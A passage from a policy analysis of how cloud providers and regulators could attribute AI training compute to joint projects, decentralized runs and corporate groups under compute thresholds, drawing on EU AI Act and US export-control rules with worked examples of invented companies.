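| All to whoever receives the model | 0 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 2.4 × 10^26 |

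The first rule puts all three companies in the top tier, but its total exceeds actual use by 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The second matches actual use and puts no company in the top tier. The third also avoids double counting and puts only Laurel in the top tier. The last puts Hawthorn and Teak in the top tier but counts the run twice.

Dividing the run by cost has the worst flaw, because adding partners lowers everyone's total. Eleven equal partners could train a model with 10^27 FLOP, ten times the threshold, and each would be assigned only 9.1 × 10^25. The model would be just as capable, and each partner could have a full copy. The rule does catch a partner that uses a lot of compute elsewhere. If Hawthorn used another 5 × 10^25 FLOP on its own projects, its total would be 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the threshold.

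Counting the full compute toward every partner avoids this, but it treats a partner that contributed two linguists the same as one that paid for the cluster. Under that rule, each institution that participated in BLOOM would be credited with the whole run.

The lead operator is the easiest company for a cloud provider to identify because it normally holds the account. It also has the engineers who know how to train such a model, so it is worth checking even if it keeps no copy of the model. But partners choose their operator, and they could choose a new company with no history or assets. The provider would then study Laurel's owners and learn nothing about Hawthorn.

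Attributing a joint run's compute to the companies that receive the trained model follows the risk most closely, because a company that holds the parameters can run the model and train it further. But the provider would need to know the terms of the partners' contract before training starts. If the partners publish the model openly, everyone receives it, so a regulator could limit the rule to companies that have a contractual right to the parameters before the public gets them.

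The best choice is probably to combine the last two rules and count the whole run toward the operator and toward every company with such a right. In this example, the result is the same as under the first rule. The results would differ if a university supplied training text in exchange for a published paper, because the combined rule would keep the university out of the top tier. Double counting does little harm when the total only decides who gets a closer check. But if Hawthorn and Teak had the same parent, the group's total should include the run only once.

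### When the partners use separate accounts

If Laurel, Hawthorn and Teak each rent their share of the compute from a different provider and pass the saved model from one cluster to the next, no provider sees more than 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The public body described earlier would not see the combined total either, because it adds up use by customer, and these are three customers with three genuine identification numbers.

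To find the run, the public body would need an identifier for the project as well as for the customer. Partners could register a joint run before it starts, and each would give the same project number to its own provider. The public body would then add up 2.4 × 10^25, 6 × 10^25 and 3.6 × 10^25 and see a single run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. This works for partners that follow the rules, but others would leave the number out, and their providers would have little reason to suspect them.

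If Laurel rents all the compute, the provider can see the whole run but not the other partners. The provider could ask Laurel who is paying for the run and who will receive the parameters. Laurel can answer both questions from a contract it already has, and a false answer would be easier to prove later than a false claim of independence.

### Whom the EU holds responsible

EU law does not divide a run's compute between partners, because its threshold applies to the model. The 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP counts in full however many companies paid for it, and the legal duties fall on the model's "provider". The European Commission's *General FAQ* defines the provider as the entity that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. A contractor such as Cerebras would therefore not normally be the provider of a model that its client sells.

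Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that the Commission's guidelines usually treat a consortium's coordinator as the provider, though the consortium itself may be the provider in some cases. If the three partners sold their model under a joint brand and Laurel coordinated the project, Laurel would probably have to notify the Commission. If Hawthorn and Teak each sold it under their own names, both would seem to fit the definition of a provider, since each had the model developed.

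A cloud provider could not copy this test unchanged, because the partners may not choose a brand until after training, when it is too late for a check, and they may never sell the model. Freshfields notes that internal use counts as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights. Three companies that kept a model for their own research could therefore have no "provider", even though they used as much compute as they would have if they had sold it.

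The Commission looks first to the model's developer, but responsibility can also pass to a customer by contract. If a developer supplies its model outside the EU and clearly excludes its use in the EU, a customer that builds the model into a system and sells that system in the EU becomes the provider instead.

### Working "for" a restricted company

The US remote-access rule comes closer to attribution by receipt. It covers computing power provided "to or for" a restricted company. Under the preamble, "for" includes customers that train a model on such a company's behalf and, as Holland & Knight quote the passage, an unrestricted customer that is "participating in the training of SI models for" a restricted company. In a joint project, that wording covers a customer that does only part of the work.

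Suppose Laurel is Norwegian, Teak is headquartered in China, and Laurel rents 2,000 H100s in Norway to train a model that both will keep. Laurel is then working partly for Teak, which pays 30 percent of the cost. The whole cluster probably counts, because the passage has no rule for dividing a cluster's TPP and every chip works on the model that Teak will receive. The cluster has 32 million TPP, above the limit of 12 million. If BIS counted only Teak's 30 percent share, the figure would be 9.6 million and the data center's suppliers would need no license.

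The answer changes if Teak supplies data and engineers but has no right to the model, because Laurel is then not obviously training it "for" Teak. Jones Day summarizes the requirement as covering access that customers use to train or supply models for restricted companies to receive, which would exclude this case. The rule might still apply if Teak's engineers log in to the cluster themselves, since that is direct access.

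Under the new control, a training run can be "for" a minor partner, because the preamble's explanation of "for" does not use the word "primary". An older test in export law, which helps decide who is the exporter, would give a different result. The regulations define the "principal party in interest" as the party that receives the "primary benefit" of a transaction, which suggests one main beneficiary. The Bureau of Industry and Security pointed to that definition in its advisory opinion on cloud computing.

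If Laurel starts the run alone and Teak joins by contract three months later, that change of use also needs a license. This holds even if a US company runs the data center, because the rule has no exception for US operators, according to WilmerHale. Suppliers that ship chips without a license must warn the recipient about such changes of use, according to National Law Review. The operator would learn about Teak only if its contract with Laurel required Laurel to disclose new partners. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) advises companies to ask who ultimately benefits from the computing, and whether an intermediary is providing model-training services for a restricted company.

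BIS can now stop such a project mainly by controlling compute. In the same rule, BIS removed the control that the AI Diffusion Rule had placed on the parameters of advanced models trained with 10^26 operations or more. If Laurel trained the model in the United States, the remote-access limit would not apply, and Laurel might be able to send Teak the finished parameters unless another control prevented it.

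The same Diffusion Rule was stricter about partial work. It offered trusted data center operators a special status if they did not train a controlled model "in whole or in part" outside a list of allied countries without permission. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also applied this condition to an operator's parents and subsidiaries, and allowed fine-tuning up to 25 percent of the original model's training operations. If three such operators had each done a third of a controlled run outside those countries without permission, all three would have broken the condition, regardless of whose run it was. BIS has since abolished that status along with the rest of the rule.

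### The majority-user test and the charge of retroactivity

The older October 2023 control in § 744.23 may also cover some joint projects. It requires a license to ship advanced chips "for an entity" based in a restricted country, and BIS maintains that this phrase has always covered the "exclusive or primary (greater than 50 percent of total compute)" remote user of a data center.

This test works poorly for joint runs. Suppose Hawthorn and Teak are both Chinese, and their project with Laurel occupies an entire data center. If use is measured by share of cost, Hawthorn has exactly 50 percent and Teak has 30, so neither has more than half, though together they have 80. If it is measured by who receives the results, each benefits from all of the compute. If it is measured by who logs in, neither is a user, because Laurel's engineers run everything. BIS describes a single primary user, which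 is some reason not to combine the two Chinese partners, but this is weak evidence because the agency may not have considered such a case.

The test also lacks a time window. If a restricted company uses 900 of a data center's 1,000 chips from January to May and none afterward, it is the primary user in those months, with 90 percent of the site's capacity, but it uses only 37.5 percent over the year.

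Critics object most to the date. National Law Review calls the reading retroactive because the 2023 rule did not expressly say that "for an entity" included selling that entity computing time. BIS was then asking the public about cloud access, and Heim and Egan wrote their December 2023 comment to answer one of its questions. BIS corrected the 2023 rules in 2024, but Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule* noted that the corrections still did not discuss whether BIS would impose further controls on cloud customers that develop large AI models. Wiley's alert on Legal 500 says that before November 2026, US controls did not stop data centers from giving remote access to restricted places.

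BIS has a partial answer. It asked about cloud customers in general, most of whom use a small part of any site, so it could have asked while still believing that a company using most of a data center was already covered. "For an entity" also naturally includes a company that buys chips and has them installed abroad. But a 50 percent test is much harder to find in those words, and an operator could not have learned of that threshold by reading the 2023 rule carefully.

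The dispute matters in practice because BIS tells companies that broke the older control to report themselves. An operator that hosted a joint run in 2024 now has to decide whether a Chinese partner was its "primary" user, using records it had no reason to keep. If BIS imposed a penalty, the operator could argue that it had no fair warning. The Supreme Court was receptive to a similar argument in 2012, when it refused to defer to the Labor Department's new reading of its own overtime rules, which would have made drug companies liable for years of past conduct.

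### Training over the internet

Projects that pool machines over the internet have no data center for such a test to measure, but they are still small. After INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect used contributors' machines in 2025 to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. It applied reinforcement learning to an existing model, so the approximation for pre-training does not give a comparable total. In March 2026, Covenant-72B's developers reported pre-training a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or roughly 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and described the run as the largest of its kind.

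That is about 1/200 of 10^26 FLOP and about eight times the compute of INTELLECT-1, which came about 16 months earlier. At that rate of growth, such a run would reach 10^26 FLOP in 2029, but two projects are a poor basis for a forecast, and finding enough participants may become harder as the runs grow.

If one did reach that size, a rule that applies only to single large customers would miss it. A participant that keeps eight chips busy for a year contributes about 10^23 FLOP, so a run of 10^26 would take roughly 1,000 such participants. Some would own their chips and have no cloud provider. The rest would look like small start-ups, each using about a thousandth of the threshold. Egan and Heim expected large runs to stand out because they need thousands of chips in one connected cluster, but this kind of run would not have one.

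Most of the attribution rules also fail. Dividing the run by share puts nobody in the top tier, and counting all of it toward every participant puts 1,000 mostly harmless participants there. Attribution by receipt doesn't help if the developers publish the model. The lead-operator rule does identify one organization, the one that chooses the model and the data and coordinates the machines. But that organization may rent almost nothing itself, so no cloud provider could check it. The regulator would have to place the duty directly on the coordinator, as the EU does with a consortium, and ask it to estimate total compute before the run begins.

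The US limit on linked data centers covers sites that pool their computing over digital links, but the license requirement depends on the supplier's knowledge. Suppose 100 participants in ten countries each add eight H100s to a run for a Chinese company, for a total of 12.8 million TPP. Even if BIS regarded their machines as linked, a supplier that sold one participant a single server would rarely know what the other 99 were doing. BIS can also notify a company individually that it needs a license for certain shipments, but it would first have to find the project.

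## Applying the rules together to one corporate group

A large corporate group usually raises several of these questions at once. Banyan, an invented AI company, has three affiliates. It owns all of Quince, which runs a chatbot, and half of Tupelo, a joint venture with an unrelated company called Medlar. It owns no shares in Myrtle but controls it through powers of attorney and a contract that gives Banyan most of Myrtle's profit. In the past twelve months, Banyan, Quince and Myrtle each used 3 × 10^25 FLOP on rented chips, and Tupelo used 5 × 10^25. The top due diligence tier starts at 10^26 FLOP in a rolling twelve-month period.

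### Six steps and who takes them

1. Identify the account holder. The provider records which company signed each contract and its registration number.
2. Link the affiliates. The customer names its owners and any company that controls it by contract, and the provider checks the answer. A public body connects accounts at different providers and settles disputes.
3. Select the workloads. The regulator decides which work counts. The customer declares how it used its chips, and the provider compares the declaration with the traffic and utilization it records.
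4. Sum over the window. Each provider totals the last twelve months for each company, and the public body combines the providers' figures for the group.
5. Compare the total with the threshold. The public body does this because no provider has the whole total.
6. Assign the tier. The public body informs the providers, which then carry out the checks.

The public body is hypothetical. Without one, each provider would have to take all six steps using only its own records and what the customer declared.

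For the first two steps, a cloud provider could use Avellar and Grunewald's list of what chip exporters should collect in high-risk cases, which includes the registration number, parent companies, beneficial owners and the percentage each holds, directors, and the intended use. They suggest then screening the customer with commercial software that searches corporate filings for hidden links. Software with incomplete or outdated data may miss a well-hidden owner, so a search that finds no hidden links is weak evidence that the customer has none.

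Banyan has a majority stake only in Quince, so counting majority-owned companies alone gives 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The total then depends on how the regulator treats Tupelo and Myrtle.

| Tupelo's compute | Group total without Myrtle | Group total with Myrtle |
|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 6 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 |
| Counted pro rata (half) | 8.5 × 10^25 | 1.15 × 10^26 |
| Counted in full | 1.1 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^26 |

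Myrtle changes the group's tier only if the provider counts half of Tupelo. If the provider leaves Tupelo out, the group is below the threshold with or without Myrtle, and if it counts Tupelo in full, the group is above the threshold either way. A regulator therefore can't judge a control test without knowing how the rule treats joint ventures.

In the earlier examples, the best combination seemed to be full attribution to a majority owner or contractual controller, and pro rata attribution when nobody has a majority. It gives the group 1.15 × 10^26 FLOP, which puts it in the top tier. But suppose that 2 × 10^25 FLOP of Quince's use was inference (answering users' requests). If inference doesn't count, every figure in the table falls by that amount, and only the largest, now 1.2 × 10^26, stays above the threshold. The preferred combination would then give 9.5 × 10^25, so the group's tier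 would depend on whether the provider believed Quince's declaration of how much of its use was inference.

### Why the comparison comes after the sum

The provider can link companies, select workloads and add up days in any order without changing the total. The comparison with the threshold has to come last, because several figures can each be below a threshold while their sum is above it. If the provider compares each company's compute with 10^26 FLOP before linking them, all four companies stay in the lower tier, because the largest figure is Tupelo's 5 × 10^25.

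Comparing compute with the tier threshold before adding it up also gives the wrong result when a group uses several providers. Suppose all four companies buy 60 percent of their compute from Ridge and 40 percent from Harbor. Even on the largest count, Ridge supplies 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP and Harbor 5.6 × 10^25, so neither supplies enough on its own to put the group in the top tier.

Linking the affiliates still helps here. If both providers know that the four companies belong together, the group crosses Egan and Heim's 80 percent warning level at Ridge and their 50 percent level at Harbor. Either provider could then ask Banyan how much it rents elsewhere. If neither has linked the companies, the largest account at either provider is Tupelo's 3 × 10^25 at Ridge, and nobody receives a warning. Once its companies are linked, a group of this size would need at least three providers to stay below the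 50 percent level at each.

The provider also has to link companies early. If the group uses its 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP evenly over a year and rents everything from Ridge, it reaches half the threshold after 4.3 months and the full threshold after 8.6. But no single company reaches half the threshold before the last day of the year. If Ridge waited for one of them to do so before tracing owners, it would start more than three months after the group had reached the full threshold.

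Selecting workloads is the only step that can safely wait until a group has passed the threshold, because deducting inference or simulation can only lower the group's total.

Once the group has a tier, the providers apply it to Banyan and the companies it owns or controls. Half of Tupelo belongs to Medlar, which uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP of its own and has a total of 7 × 10^25 even counting all of Tupelo's compute. Tupelo should get the higher of its parents' tiers, but that tier should not pass up to Medlar. Otherwise, Medlar and its other subsidiaries would face the deepest checks because Medlar's partner is a large customer.

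The public body also needs a way to find groups that a provider has failed to report. Avellar and Grunewald note that audits of exporters' customer checks rely on the exporters to flag customers above a reporting threshold, which gives some exporters an incentive not to flag them. They suggest software that compares an exporter's submitted files with its licenses and shipment records and flags any large customer without a file. The equivalent for compute would compare providers' billing totals with their ownership files.

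### When a company changes hands during the window

Restrictions based on status usually depend on who owns a company today. If Medlar were on the Entity List, the Bureau of Industry and Security's suspended Affiliates Rule would cover Tupelo, but presumably only until Banyan bought Medlar's half of Tupelo. A twelve-month total also includes compute from before the sale, so the provider needs to know who owned each company on each day of the window.

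Suppose Banyan buys Medlar's half of Tupelo on 1 July, and each company uses compute at a constant rate all year. Banyan's total on 31 December, excluding Myrtle, depends on how the provider treats Tupelo's use before the sale.

| What the provider counts | Tupelo's contribution | Group total |
|---|---|---|
| All of Tupelo's use in the window | 5 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Half of its use before the sale, all of it afterward | 3.75 × 10^25 | 9.75 × 10^25 |
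| Only its use after the sale | 2.5 × 10^25 | 8.5 × 10^25 |

The first method fits the purpose best, as it did when Walnut bought Linden. But under it, a group can jump above the threshold on the day a sale closes without using any more compute. The provider could require notice when the parties sign the deal. Large acquisitions usually take weeks or months to close, which leaves time for the check.

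Sales create the opposite problem. If a company's past use simply left with it, Banyan could sell Quince to a friendly buyer in December and buy it back in February. Between those dates, its total with all of Tupelo and without Myrtle would be 8 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 1.1 × 10^26. A safer formula keeps the history on both sides:

group total = use by current members over the whole window + use by former members on the days they belonged to the group

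Banyan's total would stay at 1.1 × 10^26 immediately after it sold Quince. The total would then fall by 2.5 × 10^24 a month as Quince's past use left the window, and would be down to the threshold after four months if the remaining companies' use did not change. The buyer would add Quince's whole 3 × 10^25 on the day of the purchase, so both totals would include some of the same compute for up to a year. The provider can't see whether Banyan kept copies, so it could keep Quince's past use in Banyan's total until Banyan signs a declaration that it kept none.

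Under EU merger law, a business's past turnover moves with it when it is sold. The European Commission starts from a group's last audited accounts, then adds the turnover of businesses the group has since bought and subtracts that of businesses it has sold. It aims to measure the group's present economic strength, and a seller normally keeps none of a sold business's turnover. But a developer can sell a subsidiary and keep a perfect copy of its main product. EU law usefully guards against sales in small pieces by treating several transactions between the same parties within two years as one.

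Some deals transfer models and staff but no shares. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI developer Inflection and paid for a license to its models, while Inflection remained a separate company. No version of the formula would count Inflection's past compute toward Microsoft's total. To cover such cases, the regulator could add a company's past use to the total of any customer that acquires its models and most of its technical staff.

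If a company based in Shenzhen bought Quince while Quince was renting 800 H100s in Norway, the data center would be providing more than 12 million TPP to a restricted company from the day of the sale. Under the remote-access rule, that change of use needs a license even though the chips are already installed. The 90-day grace period covers only services that were running before the rule appeared, and a conditional 30-day allowance that Morrison Foerster mentions is for shipments already on their way. Neither seems to cover an acquisition in 2027, so the operator would have to get a license before the sale closed or reduce Quince's capacity below the limit.

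### When a group may leave the top tier

A group's total can fall because it uses less compute, because it sells a company, or because the provider corrects a mistake. A correction should take effect at once. If Ridge misread Myrtle's contracts and Banyan never controlled Myrtle, Ridge should remove Myrtle's use from Banyan's total without waiting for it to leave the window. If Banyan did control Myrtle and the contracts have ended, Myrtle is a former member, and its past use should stay in the total until it leaves the window.

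When a customer's use falls, the regulator has to choose how long to wait before easing the requirements. Under the EU's derivatives law, the extra duties last until the firm proves it has fallen below the threshold. Under the Digital Services Act of 2022, an online platform takes on extra duties once it averages at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Commission lifts them only after the average has stayed below that level for an uninterrupted year.

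The US Securities and Exchange Commission has set a lower threshold for leaving a reporting class than for entering it. Under its 2020 amendments, a listed company entered the class with the shortest reporting deadlines when outside investors held shares worth at least $700 million. It left when their value fell below $560 million, 80 percent of the entry level.

Suppose the Banyan group has used 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP evenly over a year and then almost stops renting. Its rolling twelve-month total falls by about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP a month.

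| Condition for leaving the top tier | Months until the group leaves |
|---|---|
| Total below 10^26 FLOP | 3.4 |
| Total below 8 × 10^25 FLOP | 5.1 |
| Total below 10^26 FLOP for six months | 9.4 |
| Total below 10^26 FLOP for a year | 15.4 |

A lower exit level works well for customers whose use stays near the threshold. Fir, the weather forecaster at 1.01 × 10^26, would no longer change tiers after a short outage, but it would stay in the top tier as long as its use remained near that level. A waiting period is better for developers that pause between large training runs. A regulator could require both, so that a group leaves the top tier after six months below 8 × 10^25. The Banyan group would take about 11 months to leave under that rule.

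Whichever condition it chooses, the provider does not have to keep repeating the whole check during that time. Under US merger rules, once an investor has filed and the waiting period has ended, it can generally buy more shares in the same company for five years without filing again, unless its holding reaches the next notification threshold. A cloud provider could likewise treat an ownership check as valid for a year, unless the group's owner changes or its total doubles. The group would still answer questions about each new large training run.

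### When the owner is unknown

Suppose Ridge's file on Myrtle contains only a share register listing two individuals. Ridge does not know about the contracts with Banyan, so it counts Myrtle separately. With Tupelo counted pro rata, the group's total is then 8.5 × 10^25 instead of 1.15 × 10^26, so the tier depends on contracts that Ridge has never seen.

Export law generally makes the seller responsible for finding out about its customers. According to Wiley Rein's *Commerce Expands EAR End-User Controls With New "50 Percent Rule"* (2025), BIS warned in the Affiliates Rule that the rule "creates an affirmative duty to determine the ownership of other parties". Egan and Heim suggest that a customer whose source of funding is unclear could have to explain it or lose access to compute. A provider can use milder defaults than these when it only has to decide how closely to check a customer.

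When an owner is known but the size of its stake is not, the default is to count all of the company's compute toward that owner, which can move a whole group up a tier. Suppose Ridge learns that Banyan holds part of Plum, a developer that uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP, but not how much. Counting all of Plum would raise Banyan's total from 8.5 × 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^26. Banyan could correct this quickly by producing a share certificate and Plum's register.

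If the provider can't identify the owner and limits the account's chips instead, the size of the limit determines how many companies an evader needs. An account with 500 chips in constant use performs about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP a year, so a hidden owner would need 16 such accounts to reach 10^26 FLOP in a year. With a limit of 100 chips, it would need 80. Running 80 accounts without leaving traces such as shared engineers or payment details would be hard, especially at one provider.

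A limit does little harm to a new customer but disrupts one in the middle of a training run. For existing customers, the provider could freeze the account at its current size, set a deadline for the documents and impose the limit only if the customer misses it. The 90 days that BIS gave existing services seem long, since 50,000 chips can perform 10^26 FLOP in two months. A company that has its own share register could probably produce the documents in a month.

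Providers should also agree on when to treat a company's ownership as unknown. If Ridge accepts a signed statement from Myrtle but Harbor insists on seeing the contracts, Myrtle will move its work to Ridge. The public body could prevent this by marking a company's ownership as unresolved for all providers until one of them receives the documents.

### What each kind of mistake costs

Published estimates of compliance costs are a poor guide to the cost of wrongly putting a group in the top tier. The US figure for financial-crime compliance that Egan and Heim cite is part of a worldwide total of $274.1 billion for 2022. Both numbers come from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services and so has an interest in the subject. They cover the whole financial industry and its millions of customers, not the cost of tracing one AI developer's owners. BIS's estimates for the Affiliates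 Rule cover only filing forms.

Suppose a deep check takes the provider and the customer a combined 200 hours, at $150 an hour. A check triggered by a wrong inclusion then costs $30,000. Heim and Egan estimate that 10^26 operations cost at least $350 million, so the $30,000 is less than 0.01 percent of a top-tier customer's compute bill.

Wrong inclusion becomes expensive if the provider turns off the chips during the check. The same estimate works out to about $5 per chip-hour at the conversion used here. A customer that pays for 10,000 chips and can't use them for a week loses about $8.4 million, 280 times the cost of the check. Rental prices vary, but the gap is large enough that lower prices would not change the conclusion. Providers should therefore keep accounts running while they check, unless they have a specific reason to fear what the customer is doing.

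The cost of wrongly missing a group is much harder to estimate. It depends on how likely the group is to do harm, how likely a deeper check is to prevent it, and how bad the harm would be. Egan and Heim do not put a price on this, and Avellar and Grunewald assess the costs of their proposals only qualitatively. It is still possible to calculate how costly a miss must be to justify linking two companies on weak evidence. If *p* is the probability that they really belong together, linking them is worthwhile when:

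*p* × cost of a miss > (1 − *p*) × cost of a wrong inclusion

If the probability is 1 percent and a check costs $30,000, a miss would have to cost at least about $3 million to justify the check. If the provider also turned off 10,000 chips for a week, a miss would have to cost at least about $830 million. The same weak evidence can therefore justify asking a few more questions without justifying a suspension.

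The formula gives every missed group the same weight, but a group just above the threshold is hardly more dangerous than one just below it, which nobody would check closely anyway. Missing Banyan at 1.15 × 10^26 FLOP would matter much less than missing a group that had spread 10^27 FLOP across a dozen companies. A provider with limited staff should investigate unexplained links between large accounts before deciding whether to count Tupelo in full or by half.
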